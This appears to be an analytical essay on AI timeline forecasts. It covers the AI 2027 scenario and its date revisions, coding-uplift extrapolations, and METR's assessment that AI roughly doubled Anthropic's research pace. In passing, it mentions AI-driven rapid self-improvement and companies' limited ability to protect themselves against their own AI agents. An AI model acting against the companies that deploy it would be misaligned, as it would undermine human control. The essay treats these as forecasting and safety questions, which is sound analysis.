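Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal amounts of progress, although a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

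### Where forecasts ran too fast

Company leaders were the main exception to this pattern. Todd finds that events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. His own median forecast that leading AI companies' annualized revenue would be $225 billion at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on total output and employment by now.

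A panel that underestimates test scores can still be right about how slowly AI changes the economy. The institute's definition of AGI requires strong performance in every non-physical occupation, and many of these have no good benchmark. The panel's underestimates are therefore a strong reason to expect AI to reach benchmark scores earlier than forecast, but a weaker reason to expect AGI well before 2050.

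The best-known fast forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding and AI research by 2027 and then improves itself very quickly. The team later grades the scenario against events and revises its dates:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | fully autonomous coding | 2027 |
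| January 2026 | fully autonomous coding | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | automated coder | 60% chance by January 2030 (Halstead) |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The January entry comes from a Romanian report, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which also gives 2034 as the team's new date for superintelligence. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said at the time that many people had moved their dates later as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. Three months later the dates began to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using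 AI for that work. A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar standard for AI research.

By August 2026, events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Changes in politics and security came more slowly. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and American companies were less able to protect themselves against their own AI agents than the scenario assumed.

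A forecast that comes true at 75% of its predicted speed is impressive for such a detailed scenario. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose the measures and did the grading themselves, and most of the scenario's dramatic events lie after August 2026. The score so far is better evidence that they can predict near-term progress than that the rapid self-improvement later in the scenario will happen.

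### Turning a speed-up into a date

The August update relies most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the forecasters assume that the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

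doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 4.2

4.2 doublings × 5 months = 21 months

This gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible uplift, and starting from that value moves the date to 2030. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April survey. Starting from 4, with a doubling time of three and a half months, the date is May 2027.

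Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three extrapolations. The August update acknowledges that its writers may have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views, although they tried to pick them before looking at the results.

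### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI makes AI research faster, the next models arrive sooner and can speed up research further. A trend measured before this started would underestimate future progress. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining internal test scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

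METR's main finding is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR puts the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

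That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. METR also thinks the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change in pace look larger than it is. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest.

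How steady progress looks also depends on whether internal models are counted. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress has been steady except for a single jump at Mythos. The company's unreleased models don't fit that reading.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Staff mostly use AI as an assistant, and it cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

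In informal polls, employees gave a far higher estimate, saying the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's speed-up does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Experiments may also still have to wait for chips, however fast people write the code, which would help explain the gap between 12 and two.

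Outsiders cannot check much of the assessment, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He writes that he shares many of METR's conclusions, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of fast progress but be deterred by evidence of poorly understood risks.

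Anthropic plans stronger security for when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August the company wrote that its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

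### The forecasts that followed

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures team published new dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's figures lead to about the same number:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The forecasters put this five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

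The team's estimates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. Extending recent progress in research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The team also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave February 2027. This result is the least convincing, because it relies on the few matching runs of a model that had just failed its most important test. The team could not establish why the model had been wrong.

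Most of these methods depend on data from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate sources. The starting figure is also uncertain. If the speed-up were 1.4, as it is when other companies' models are included, and AI accounted for the same 80% of it, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.32. That is close to what some forecasters expected before the assessment. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

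Lifland and colleagues point out that a speed-up in overall progress is more significant than an equal speed-up in staff productivity. Progress needs chips as well as people, so making staff 1.7 times as productive would normally speed up progress by a smaller factor.

Whether the speed-up continues, grows or ends matters more than its present size. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace. If progress stays twice as fast, reaching it takes two years. If the pace doubles again after the first year, it takes a year and a half. If the speed-up ends after a year, it takes three years. Today's pace is the same in all three cases, so METR's estimate of it cannot show which one will happen.

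### Why the fast and slow views remain apart

Whether the speed-up continues depends partly on supply. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, which changed several times during the assessment. Forecasters on the institute's panel expect much slower growth in one important input, data-centre capacity. Their median forecast for the world's largest data centres is 92 gigawatts in 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year.

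AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If they kept growing 2.7-fold a year, they alone would pass 92 gigawatts in early 2027. The two figures cover different sets of buildings, but the panel's forecast clearly implies that the growth of AI computing will soon slow a great deal. Expecting this slowdown is a good reason to forecast later dates, unless one also expects better algorithms to make up for it.

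Forecasters also disagree about how well test results predict real work. Those who expect AGI around 2050 can accept every benchmark record and still doubt that AI will soon handle jobs with unclear goals and little feedback. Murray adds that the "enormous inertia" of the real world delays social change even when the technology works. These doubts matter less for the AI Futures forecasts, because their first milestones concern work inside AI companies, where tasks are unusually easy to test and employees adopt new tools quickly. AI could therefore automate much of AI research while most other workplaces change slowly, in which case both camps would be partly right.

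The International AI Safety Report, whose latest full edition is from February 2026, gives a range of outcomes instead of a date. Its experts consider anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration possible. This range is hard to prove wrong and doesn't help in choosing between the two views. But it is a fair summary of expert opinion, and a government that plans for only one end of it is taking a large risk.

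Politics adds uncertainty that technical trends can't capture. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow improvements to its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled covers the weeks before and after the call, so it does not test whether a slowdown would work.

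Since August, the AI Futures team has stated that its forecasts assume development as fast as technically feasible. That assumption makes the forecasts easier to interpret but harder to grade. If a milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, the team may have misjudged the technology, or companies may have developed it more slowly than they could have. The forecast may also help cause a slowdown, because Lifland and colleagues use it to argue for an industry-wide pause.

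The condition can also change whether a milestone sounds likely. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance of a milestone by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 40% chance of happening. The overall chance is then 46% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10%), so the same person could call the milestone likely if there is no slowdown, but unlikely overall. The institute's question about AGI has no such condition, so part of the difference between its panel's forecasts and the AI Futures team's may come from different expectations about what governments and companies will allow.
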